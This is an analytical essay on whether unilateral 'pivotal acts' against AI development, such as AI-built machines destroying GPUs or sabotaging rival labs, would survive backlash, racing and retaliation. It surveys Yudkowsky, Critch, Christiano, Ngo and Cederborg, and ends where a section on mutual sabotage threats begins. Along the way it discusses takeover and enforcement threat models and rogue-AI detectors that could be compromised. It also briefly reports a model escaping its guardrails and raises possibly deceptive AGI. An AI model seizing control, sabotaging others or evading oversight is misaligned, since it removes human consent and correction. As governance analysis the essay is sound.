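# Would a Unilateral Act Against AI Development Last? Backlash, Retaliation and Legitimacy

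## What a unilateral intervention is, and what it would have to outlast

A unilateral intervention against AI development is an act by which one company, state or small group stops or limits other people's work on AI without their consent. It could be an export ban, a cyberattack on a data centre, an air strike on a chip factory, or something that only a very advanced AI could carry out. Those who propose such acts mostly fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and doubt that its makers could control it. Even if the act succeeded, the people it targeted would still have most of their knowledge and money, as well as a new grievance, and they might start again.

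### Why one careful project may not be enough

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Even if one developer solves it, or is careful enough never to build a dangerous system, the others can still build one. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) roughly estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argued that if all the big developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Building a safe but weak AI doesn't help either, because it doesn't stop a rival from building a dangerous one six months later.

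Yudkowsky gave no derivation for those numbers, but later estimates of the gap between developers are of the same order. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures measure the time needed to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how far superintelligence lies beyond it. Theft could shorten those times, as Barnett and Scher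 (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that AI companies' security falls far short of what would keep out a determined state.

One reply is that the careful project could use its lead to build defences that limit the harm from a careless AI built later. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because some technologies, mainly biological weapons in their account, look much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. If defence can keep up, much of the case for stopping other people by force goes away.

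### Pivotal acts and the acute risk period

Yudkowsky concluded that whoever first has a powerful and controllable AI must use it to perform a "pivotal act". The term was originally very broad. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and adds that researchers had come to use it for events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. Some of the entry's examples coerce nobody, such as copying fifty researchers' brains into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they have decades or centuries to work on alignment. In most of the debate, the term now refers more narrowly to a single action by a small group, usually with the help of advanced AI, that removes the danger of others building uncontrolled AI.

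The stretch of time that such an act is supposed to close is the acute risk period, during which some actor could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. (LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on the forum where much of this debate takes place, casts the net wider and counts any means of destroying civilisation, nuclear war included.)

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy graphics processing units, the chips used to train most large AI models, across the world. He does not recommend it. *AGI Ruin* explains that every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public and still get a hearing. He therefore chose an example he could disown, by telling anyone who objects that it is only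 "a mild overestimate" of the power required. He gave a second reason in his reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), in which Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues that many institutions and states should reach the same outcome gradually, through what he calls a pivotal process. Yudkowsky answered that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary pivotal acts are, since a vague plan always sounds gentler than a specific one.

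Literally burning every GPU would still leave the chip factories and the engineers who know how to run them, so production would resume unless the tiny machines kept burning new chips or somebody policed the factories. The intervention therefore has to include enforcement for as long as the danger lasts. It also needs a powerful AI. Yudkowsky insists that no weak act would work, because stopping every other developer on Earth takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power is itself dangerous.

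### Coercive, unilateral, covert

People arguing about these proposals often treat three features as one. An act is coercive if it makes others stop against their will, unilateral if one actor decides on it alone, and covert if those behind it hide it. Each can occur without the others. A company that announces it won't train larger models acts unilaterally, but openly and without coercing anyone. Two companies that privately agree to slow down act covertly, but they decide together and coerce no one.

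An enforceable treaty would involve coercion without the other two. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and bans large training runs. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. That country would not have consented to any of this, so a treaty could still provoke backlash, though more states would stand behind the threat than if one acted alone.

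A government can also act unilaterally. Barnett and Scher describe, and reject, a scenario in which the US government races to superintelligence, uses it to shut down competing projects, and perhaps forces other nations into an American-led regime. An elected government has a standing at home that no AI company has, but the Chinese government would still see it as one actor deciding for everyone.

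These features should provoke different reactions. Retaliation requires someone to blame, so secrecy may delay it. But people can't choose to comply with a rule nobody has announced, so a secret saboteur has to keep sabotaging.

### How long is long enough

An intervention is durable enough if *H*, how long it keeps anyone from building dangerous AI, is at least as large as *N*, how long it needs to do so. A five-year delay would be long enough if *N* is three years but not if *N* is thirty.

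Most published values of *N* are long. Barnett and Scher say that a halt must last "as long as we need", which might be years, decades or centuries. Scher and colleagues plan for decades. They think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still not be enough. Their conditions for ending the halt include years of success in alignment research and an established consensus that its methods work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members wrote the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, gives a shorter figure. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but action by the American and Chinese governments delays it by ten years. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development should be spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In the discussion under the announcement, some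 readers wanted a delay of more than 25 years.

These writers share much of their outlook, and none of them has measured anything. *N* is a guess about how hard an unsolved research problem is. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research would choose a far smaller number. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy. They may be right, but their estimate of decades depends on that judgment.

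It would also be hard to tell when *N* had passed. Finke looked at the major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval armaments, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty altogether because it has achieved its purpose. An actor who imposed a block unilaterally would have to decide alone when *N* had passed, and persuade everyone else that the judgment was honest.

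An intervention might need to last only until a better arrangement can take over, which would make *N* smaller. Barnett and Scher divide a halt along these lines, into a short-term pause of months to years and a long-term moratorium that the pause gives time to prepare. A two-year block could then be plenty. But *H* and *N* would no longer be independent, because the lasting arrangement needs the cooperation of the states that the intervention was aimed at. If the intervention leaves them angry, that arrangement takes longer to build, so the same act can lengthen *H* but lengthen *N* by more.

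As for *H*, a block can lose its effect even if nobody fights it. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have been cutting the computation required to train an AI to a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous AI would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that an enforcer reliably prevents any training run above 10²⁴, the ceiling in their draft treaty. Threefold yearly improvement would eliminate that hundredfold margin in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth around two years of ordinary progress, so a single breakthrough could eliminate much of the margin at once. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. A lone actor who destroys hardware has no comparable control over research, although removing the machines on which researchers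 test ideas might slow them down. Barnett and Scher list the size of that effect as an open question.

### How people could undo it

Backlash is any reaction to an intervention that works against its aim. It takes several forms.

- Secret rebuilding means restarting a stopped programme in hidden, dispersed or hardened form, as when a government that has lost its data centres puts the next ones inside military bases where no inspector may go.
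- Racing means that rivals speed up, for instance because a company that expects a competitor to shut it down next year cuts its safety testing in order to finish this year.
- Retaliation is harm done in return to the actor held responsible, and it could be anything from a lawsuit or a trade embargo to a missile.
- Loss of cooperation is quieter: a country whose laboratories have just been sabotaged is unlikely to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

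Conflict within the acting group can also make the block fail, even if no outsider acts against it. Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, assumes for the sake of argument that an intervention has removed every outside competitor, and argues that internal pressure could still force the winning group to hurry. For example, a faction that fears losing control of the group to another faction has a reason to launch its preferred AI while it still can.

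How quickly any of this could happen depends partly on construction times. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned build for a one-gigawatt data centre, and about four months as the fastest completed build of a frontier AI facility. Those figures are for builders working openly with chips available. Someone rebuilding in secret after an attack that also destroyed the chips would presumably need longer.

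### AI in December 2026, and four answers

Scher and colleagues recount that in the five years to late 2025, AI went from systems that could not hold a conversation to ones that solve hard exam questions. The next threshold they watch for is AI that does AI research by itself, because superintelligence might then follow within months or a few years. Some independent experts gave median dates for it between 2028 and 2033. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and said it was somewhat more confident in them. Anyone who thinks a forced stop might be necessary has reason to ask now whether it would last.

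People give four different answers. One, which Critch has done much to develop, is that coercion defeats itself because rivals who feel threatened race harder and trust less. The opposite view is that backlash doesn't matter if the act is strong enough, because people who have no means of rebuilding cannot undo it, however much they resent it. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think rival states can restrain one another for a long time by each threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Others think limits on AI will last only if the people living under them accept that whoever made the rules had the right to do so.

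## The case that coercive acts provoke what they are meant to stop

Critch argued against pivotal acts in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a post from April 2022, about two months before *AGI Ruin*. He was responding to a view he had heard from dozens of people in and around effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Some of them said half-jokingly that an AI lab should melt the world's chip factories as soon as it could. When he pressed them, at least a dozen turned out to be serious. The post sets out their reasoning in three steps, using "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.

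1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware, such as drones carrying tiny electromagnetic-pulse charges.

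Critch accepts the first step, and he would accept the second if "the group allows" were changed to "the world allows". That change explains why he rejects the third. Somebody may have to stop the other projects, but it doesn't follow that the AI company must do it alone, by force, at the last minute. Critch argues that well before the company has AGI, it will probably have developed other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't believed such things were possible, and those outsiders could then help to regulate everyone.

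Critch calls the move to the third step a fallacy. One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments and given up on them, and that "this is the UN's job" is no help to someone who can't get the UN to care. The reader seems right about the logic. Adding the premise that nobody else will act in time fills most of the gap in the argument, so the disagreement is about whether that premise is true. But Critch also objects that a company would do harm merely by having such a plan.

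### Harm that starts with the plan

Critch uses "forcibly" broadly. The term covers hacking competitors and destroying their machines, as well as making threats and running AI-written media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means.

A company that plans a coercive act has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to be bad at working with other institutions, which will then avoid the company. Distrust also grows inside the company. A small founding team may share a feeling of "us against the world", but as the team grows, its members know one another less well, some leave for other employers, and a new hire who voices an ordinary doubt begins to look like a possible defector. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive might worry that an engineer willing to invade other companies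 for the greater good could leave with a thumb drive and use the AI against the executive. If the team obtains a powerful technology, he expects it to feel pressure to use the technology quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the team down.

Rivals would also learn of the plan from staff who change jobs. They would then see a contest in which the winner takes everything, including the chance to apply its own theory of how to make AI safe, and they would take more risks to win. Their employees may also fear being injured if an attack on the company's hardware goes wrong.

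Critch lists only one harm from the act itself, which is a risk of accident. An AGI allowed to carry out such a large attack, or even design it, might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers don't understand. Nearly all the backlash in his argument comes earlier, and could come years before anyone destroys a chip. If rivals who hear of the plan speed up enough to reach dangerous AI a year sooner, the planner has a year less to make its own AI safe, and dropping the plan later may not recover that year.

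The racing and the fear both depend on rivals finding out about the plan, or at least suspecting it. A tiny group that kept its plan secret would avoid both, but would still feel pressure to act rashly. Another of Critch's readers doubted that a lab's attitude matters at all, and argued that an aligned AGI would talk its makers out of a pivotal act if it were a bad idea and into it if it were a good one. Rivals can predict this, so on this view the makers' earlier intentions shouldn't affect the race. That is a lot to expect of rivals, who would have to trust, years before somebody else's AGI exists, that it will be aligned, and with values they can live with.

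### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI's early history offers a rough test of this argument. In 2016 Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The following year two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that avoiding one was part of OpenAI's goal. In the same letter, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they said they feared that Musk himself would keep absolute control of the company as it neared AGI, whatever he intended at the time.

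Both kinds of distrust that Critch describes appear in the letters, and fear of what one laboratory might do with AGI was among the stated reasons for running a second one. We can't tell from the letters how much faster anyone worked because of that fear. DeepMind may also never have had the intention that the letter writers feared. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024), Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of what the letters say about DeepMind "absolute rubbish".

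If de Freitas is right, this gives Critch only partial support. It is evidence that fear of a rival's intentions can matter, but if rivals will suspect a leading laboratory whatever it intends, a laboratory gains less by sincerely giving up pivotal acts.

### Who should hold the off switch

Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He prefers weapons that disable hardware to explosives, which do more damage to everything else. But for the reasons above, he rejects the idea that the companies developing AGI should be the ones planning to build those weapons.

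The targeted country could still retaliate, as with an enforceable treaty, and Critch doesn't explain why it would resent a coalition less than a company. Idea B also concerns only AI developers, so it leaves open whether one government could hold the weapons. His second post goes further and argues against any actor trying to bring about the whole change alone.

That post describes the alternative, the pivotal process. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it, even though the finished system might be the same. Critch doesn't predict that the process will succeed,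 but he thinks it is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains or keep alarming rivals.

One of his readers asked what would happen if the emitters were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI was in China or Russia. Another said the hard part is showing that a pivotal process exists, since nobody had proposed one as concrete as destroying the hardware. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied mainly that a pivotal act may turn out to be necessary.

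Critch's later work is much gentler. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he hopes to preserve industries that specifically care for humans, so that some businesses always have a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive.

### Do demonstrations persuade outsiders?

The alternative depends on outsiders responding to evidence, and by 2026 they had plenty of it. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. Lieu cited an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its guardrails. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) describes the bill as requiring large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, or cut off customers, on request or in a crisis. The bill resembles Idea A, but is milder and domestic. Elected outsiders proposed it after a public failure, much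 as Critch would have hoped, though a bill that has been introduced may never be passed or enforced.

Events in September were worse for Critch's argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that some laboratories were asking for a slowdown, and that OpenAI revealed an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "nothing else matters". Bessent already believed that AI is powerful, and he concluded that America had to win. A demonstration of capability can therefore start the race that Critch blames on threats, even when nobody has made a threat. Evidence that AI is *uncontrollable* might be a better argument for slowing down, but it is harder to produce on demand.

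Demonstrations also take time, so it matters how suddenly AI improves. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* (2026) points out that the sharp jump in capabilities Yudkowsky expected had not happened, even though AI companies were already using AI heavily in their research. A commenter replied that this was unsurprising while humans were still the bottleneck. If the commenter is right, outsiders have had a few years of warning and may not get many more.

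### Who agrees, and why

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger in several ordinary ways, by speeding up alignment research, showing convincingly what unaligned AI could do, and taking up the opportunities an unaligned AI would have used to grow. He also objects that a laboratory powerful enough to take away everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks governments would respond more strongly, and a covert takeover would be harder, than Yudkowsky allows.

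In the same post, Christiano says there is a good chance the world would respond to AI risk "in a totally unproductive way", and that COVID further lowered his confidence in its response. He claims only that ordinary policy influence, though unlikely to succeed, has a better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), published by Victoria Krakovna, collects unattributed opinions from eight team members on the 43 claims in *AGI Ruin*. The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among the four they disagreed with most. They thought it necessary to end the acute risk period, but rejected the assumption that a few actors would end it with one discrete, unilateral action. One member mostly agreed with the claim and disliked only the word "act", thinking that a strategy at human speed would probably be enough.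 Another objected strongly, and expected that a tiny group would want to build a very ambitious AGI while the vast majority of the world would support not building it.

The eight team members were much less united on whether the world can cooperate to avoid AGI. Three of the four comments on that question came under "unclear", although one of them suggested that cooperation between Western laboratories might be feasible and might suffice. The respondents worked for a company that a pivotal act might target, and they were judging whether such an act is needed, not whether its effects would last.

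Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argues more broadly in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that people resist anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever their stated motives, because good arguments are often used as cover. His examples are all reactions to peaceful behaviour. When AI safety advocates raised money, sought influence in governments or favoured keeping models private, they met hostile journalism and a movement in favour of faster, open-source AI. Ngo warns of a loop in which each failed attempt at control makes worried people more worried, so they seek more control and provoke more resistance. Sabotage would presumably provoke a stronger reaction than fundraising. A later reviewer of the post replied that AI safety would have become polarised anyway once American voters noticed it. If so, some of Ngo's examples may have little to do with power-seeking.

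Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2026 that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds the possibility plausible enough to work on. His doubt weakens the second of Critch's three steps, which Critch himself accepts. If a careless rival probably would not destroy the world, the case for attacking it is poor even if the attack would provoke nobody.

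### Forecasts and judgements

Much of Critch's argument consists of forecasts that evidence could count against. The record of US chip export controls, for example, bears on whether rivals speed up when they feel threatened. They might instead spend their money on guards and hidden data centres, or complain to a government, and either could slow them down. Evidence could also show whether secretive teams fall out as they grow. Critch offers no data on any of this and doesn't estimate the size of the effects.

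Other parts rest on a judgement about who may use force. One part of Critch's post is titled "It Matters Who Does Things", and someone who shares that view could condemn a company for destroying its competitors' property even if nobody retaliated. Someone else could accept every forecast and still think property rights count for little next to extinction. Critch's original wording blurred the forecasts and the judgement together. He first wrote of "legitimate" regulatory efforts, but a reader complained that the word mixed up several objections, such as that a plan won't work and that the authorities haven't approved it. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors".

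Even if all the forecasts are right, they don't show that backlash would undo an act that had already succeeded. The rivals Critch describes race because they still have chips. The governments in Christiano's forecast are responding to the prospect of a takeover, and the critics Ngo describes were resisting people who had attacked nobody. If a laboratory had destroyed every advanced chip and could keep destroying new ones, people would be just as frightened and much angrier, but they would have no such chips left to train an AI on.

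## The case that a strong enough act leaves no room for backlash

Yudkowsky and Bensinger think anger at such an act matters only if it can bring dangerous AI back. Their reasoning, which runs through several posts and comments, has three steps. First, if the default outcome is extinction, we should compare the harm from backlash with extinction, not with peace. Second, an act that removes the means of building AI, and keeps them removed, needs nobody's consent. Third, the alternatives that sound gentler also turn out to need force when they are described in detail.

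### Backlash compared with extinction

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch called his own approach "safer". Bensinger made the first step of the opposing case in a comment under it, replying that "safer" can mean either that an action is unlikely to *cause* a bad outcome or that a bad outcome is unlikely to *follow* it, whatever the cause. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which by his account banned COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing led to much more. Similarly, a laboratory that gives up pivotal acts will never start a war by attacking a rival's data centres, but the rival's AI could still kill everyone.

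How likely the act must be to work depends on how likely extinction is without it. Let *d* be the chance of extinction if nobody acts and *s* the chance that the act works, and assume the worst about backlash, so that a failed act always ends in extinction. Acting then gives humanity a better chance of survival whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *d*. The act needs more than a 5% chance of working if *d* is 95%, and more than a 90% chance if *d* is 10%.

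Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made much the same point in the thread. He wrote that people who think doom is very likely may favour acts that make the outcome more variable, while people who are slightly more optimistic find such acts much less attractive. Bensinger didn't accept that he was gambling, and compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock.

The act should be compared with the best alternative, though, rather than with doing nothing. If preparing for it spoils a treaty that might have worked, as Critch would expect, that also counts against the act. Bensinger can mostly ignore this because he gives the alternatives such low odds. He estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. Kulveit gave the same range for acts that people plan as pivotal acts, and neither explained where the estimate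 came from.

### Who runs the immune system?

In response to Critch's "AI immune system", the shared network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters, Yudkowsky asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" that controlled the emitters and how it would monitor every computer. He asked what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He also asked whether, to spare civilians, AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones.

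Yudkowsky is right that the immune system would need coercion, but it wouldn't necessarily provoke as much backlash as a network imposed by one laboratory. A state that installs emitters on its own territory has agreed to them, so only the states that refuse have to be forced. If one laboratory imposes the network, nobody has agreed to it, and every government has a reason to resist.

Bensinger's objection to the process is mostly about speed. He already expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and he thinks the world has only a few years once a group knows how to build AGI. Each committee that has to approve a plan uses up some of that time. He also worries that when a plan has many actors and layers, it is hard to see which part is supposed to save the world, and so hard to notice if no part would.

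### A less destructive act

Bensinger would like an act that is less destructive than melting GPUs and easier to align an AI to carry out. He suggests using AGI to build whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains that are accurate enough to think as those people do. Thousands of fast-running copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. In Arbital's version of this idea, the copies do alignment research rather than this kind of policing.

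Most people would keep their computers, so they would have less to be angry about. But stepping in "locally" might mean sabotaging a laboratory on a Chinese military base, and China would presumably treat that as an attack however few machines it lost.

The emulations may also arrive too late. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that they could arrive several years after AGI, but probably not within months, because preparing, slicing and scanning a brain is slow physical work. Each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run at up to about five times human speed. A thousand copies would need at least ten million chips and cost $175 billion to $700 billion a year. A much smarter AI could perhaps design something cheaper, but its makers would have to trust that AI,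 which Bensinger's example was meant to avoid.

The copies might also be untrustworthy. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulated person would be a mostly aligned AGI "in a sense", but warns that they would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

### Kulveit's objection to sharp turns

Kulveit thinks the idea of a pivotal act leads people to look for single, powerful actions and overlook measures that work gradually, such as one with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Bensinger expects AI to improve in a sudden jump and humanity to be saved, if at all, by an equally sudden turn. Kulveit suspects that both views rest on the same hidden assumption.

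Bensinger said he was relying on two ordinary claims, not on a general belief in jumps. The first is that AGI is an invention, so at some point it goes from not working to working. The second is that general intelligence is very useful once you have it. Kulveit's example also has a weakness that he didn't discuss. If the measure won over a fifth of the remaining careless developers every year, about a third of the original group would still be careless after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and on Yudkowsky's view one is enough to kill everyone.

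A similar exchange took place under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. A critic wrote that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. The reply was that AGI is a new kind of event, and that you can't use a general rule about complex systems to recognize an exception to it. That seems fair but incomplete. The critic answered that armed men storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but that most of a nuclear power station's safety comes from many layers of ordinary precautions. A pivotal act would also have to do something like keep the world's other reactors safe for the next thirty years, which storming one control room doesn't do.

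Kulveit's objection also bears on backlash, though neither man drew the connection. An act can make backlash irrelevant only if the actor is overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else. If AI improves in a sudden jump, the first group to make it might be that strong for a while. If AI improves steadily and the nearest rival is seven months behind, as Finke estimates China is, the rival can use AI that is nearly as good to defend itself, hide its chips and retaliate. No sudden jump had happened by 2026, so a backlash-proof act looks less feasible, though a jump could still come.

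### One blow, or thirty years of enforcement

Even an overwhelmingly strong actor still has to ensure that the AI carrying out the act is safe.

1. The act succeeds only if nobody can build dangerous AI until alignment research has caught up.
2. During that time, some of the people it stopped will try to rebuild or retaliate, and they will adapt to whatever enforcement they meet.
3. Stopping opponents who adapt, for years, takes a more capable and more independent AI than hitting them once.
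4. Until alignment is solved, a more capable and independent AI is harder to trust.
5. So an AI weak enough to trust may manage the blow but not the enforcement, and an AI strong enough for the enforcement may be too dangerous to use.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger already accept something close to the fourth premise. Bensinger advises picking the act that is easiest to align an AI to do, out of all those that would end the acute risk period. Backlash shortens that list, because an act that people can undo in two years does not end the period.

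The time involved could be very long. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities of the day, and wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. The illustrative dangerous AI needs 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better algorithms have been cutting such requirements threefold a year. Even if the loss of hardware slowed this to a factor of 1.5 a year, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 190,000 over thirty years. A single H100 could then do the training in roughly two weeks, so an enforcer that started by looking for giant data centres would eventually have to find individual chips.

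Detection is hard in other ways too. Under Critch's post, the commenter anonymousaisafety, who builds hardware and software systems for a living, sketched a way to secure the immune system's detector. A group of machines would inspect internet traffic. Each could send only encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a central computer with no outside connection, and people would review every alert before anyone fired. Someone who took over one of the machines might still forge an alert and choose where the strike landed. The detector could also fail to recognise a rogue AI.

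Another commenter replied that anyone building such a detector has four bad options. An imprecise detector shuts down everybody's computers if it is quick to fire, and misses the rogue AI if it is slow to fire. A precise detector that never receives updates has to recognise AI designs invented after it was finished. A precise detector that does receive updates can be compromised by attackers who go after the people writing them. Thirty years of enforcement would seem to require the last kind, and therefore an AI or a very large staff that keeps learning about new threats while under attack.

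*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that security in full generality is as hard as alignment. Physical defenses don't protect you from an AI that talks you out of your own goals, and no one can tell whether that has happened without working out what your goals really were. This problem arises mainly when opponents have a persuasive AI of their own. If the initial act removed everyone else's AI, the enforcer could manage with less security.

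That is also the best reason to doubt the third premise. People without advanced chips adapt at human speed, and advanced chip factories are few, large and hard to hide. If the enforcer kept its own AI while everyone else lost theirs, maintaining the block might be easier than imposing it, at least until better algorithms made old or ordinary chips dangerous. The argument shows that backlash can raise the capability required, but not by how much.

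### Two ways out

One reply is to choan act that leaves nobody able to retaliate, which would mean removing weapons as well as the means to rebuild AI. A country that has lost every GPU still has its missiles and submarines. To remove those too, the AI would have to disarm every nuclear state at about the same time. That is a much bigger task than burning chips, so it makes the problem of trust worse.

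The other reply is to use the time won to build a proper regime. One LessWrong commenter suggests that AIs limited to particular tasks could improve computer security and chip tracking, which would make an international moratorium more reliable, and that people could then use the moratorium to learn to align somewhat stronger AIs, and so on. The first AI would then need to hold the block for perhaps two years instead of thirty. This reply seems more promising to me because it weakens the first premise and doesn't require a stronger AI.

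It also gives up part of the original claim. A regime needs governments to admit inspectors, share information and keep their promises, but the act would have just attacked those same governments. Another commenter in that discussion expected a surprise act of this kind to destroy trust and increase conflict. Even if opponents couldn't rebuild a single data centre, their backlash could still prevent the regime, and the AI would then have to keep enforcing the block.

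Yudkowsky's recent writing puts more weight on law. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) argues that force is different for the people living under it when they can predict and avoid it, even if the law behind it is unjust. When a state's monopoly on force works, violence comes from a short list of known sources, and people can learn the rules. This bears on the second premise, because a developer who knows that enforcers will ignore projects below a certain size can stay below it, while one who fears a secret saboteur has more reason to hide everything. Predictable enforcement should therefore meet fewer determined opponents, and a less capable enforcer might be enough.

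### Pressure inside the winning group

Even if all of this works and no outsider can ever build a rival AI, the winners might still hurry. Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects* describes how this could happen under assumptions very generous to the winners.

A group of people keeps improving a method for making themselves smarter, and tries each new version on only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. The group then builds a limited AI that uploads them all, keeps them sane and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. A majority vote can launch a "Sovereign AI", the powerful system that will shape the future, or take away members' votes. The most recently enhanced members realise that the latest version has changed their values. They will probably lose their votes if the others find out, so they want to launch soon, using a popular design that nobody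 has examined thoroughly. They are also the cleverest members and probably the most persuasive. They can truthfully say that waiting is dangerous, because the next version might produce someone who hides a change of values.

Cederborg thinks the rest of the group might not notice a flaw in the design, since building an AI that pursues a given goal and judging whether the goal is good are different skills. His example is Parliamentarian CEV, a proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, with a kind of parliament to settle their disagreements. The proposal gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and this went unnoticed for years.

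The scenario is elaborate, and Cederborg accepts that every detail makes it less likely. He offers it as a counterexample to the belief that removing competitors guarantees plenty of time. In his second scenario, which needs no uploads, a large population controls the limited AI, and launching the Sovereign AI takes a two-thirds vote. The majority has enough votes today, but a minority with different values grows every year. If support stands at 70% and falls by one point a year, the majority will lose the power to launch in a little over three years, even if the research needs thirty years.

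The group could ask the limited AI to refuse any launch for thirty years, and members would agree to this most easily before they knew which faction would lose influence. But if no majority could reverse the refusal, the group would be unable to correct a mistake, and allowing a majority to reverse it would bring back the pressure to launch.

Cederborg first called the post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". A reader objected that a pivotal act buys ample time by definition. Another reader answered with Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, which counts as a pivotal act even though they might fail to solve alignment. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because he hadn't meant to imply that launching the limited AI was good. A third reader remarked that nobody may be able to tell beforehand whether an act would be pivotal. In that case, a group would have to decide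 whether to attack everyone else's hardware without knowing if the attack would be pivotal.

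## The case that rival states can restrain each other by threatening sabotage

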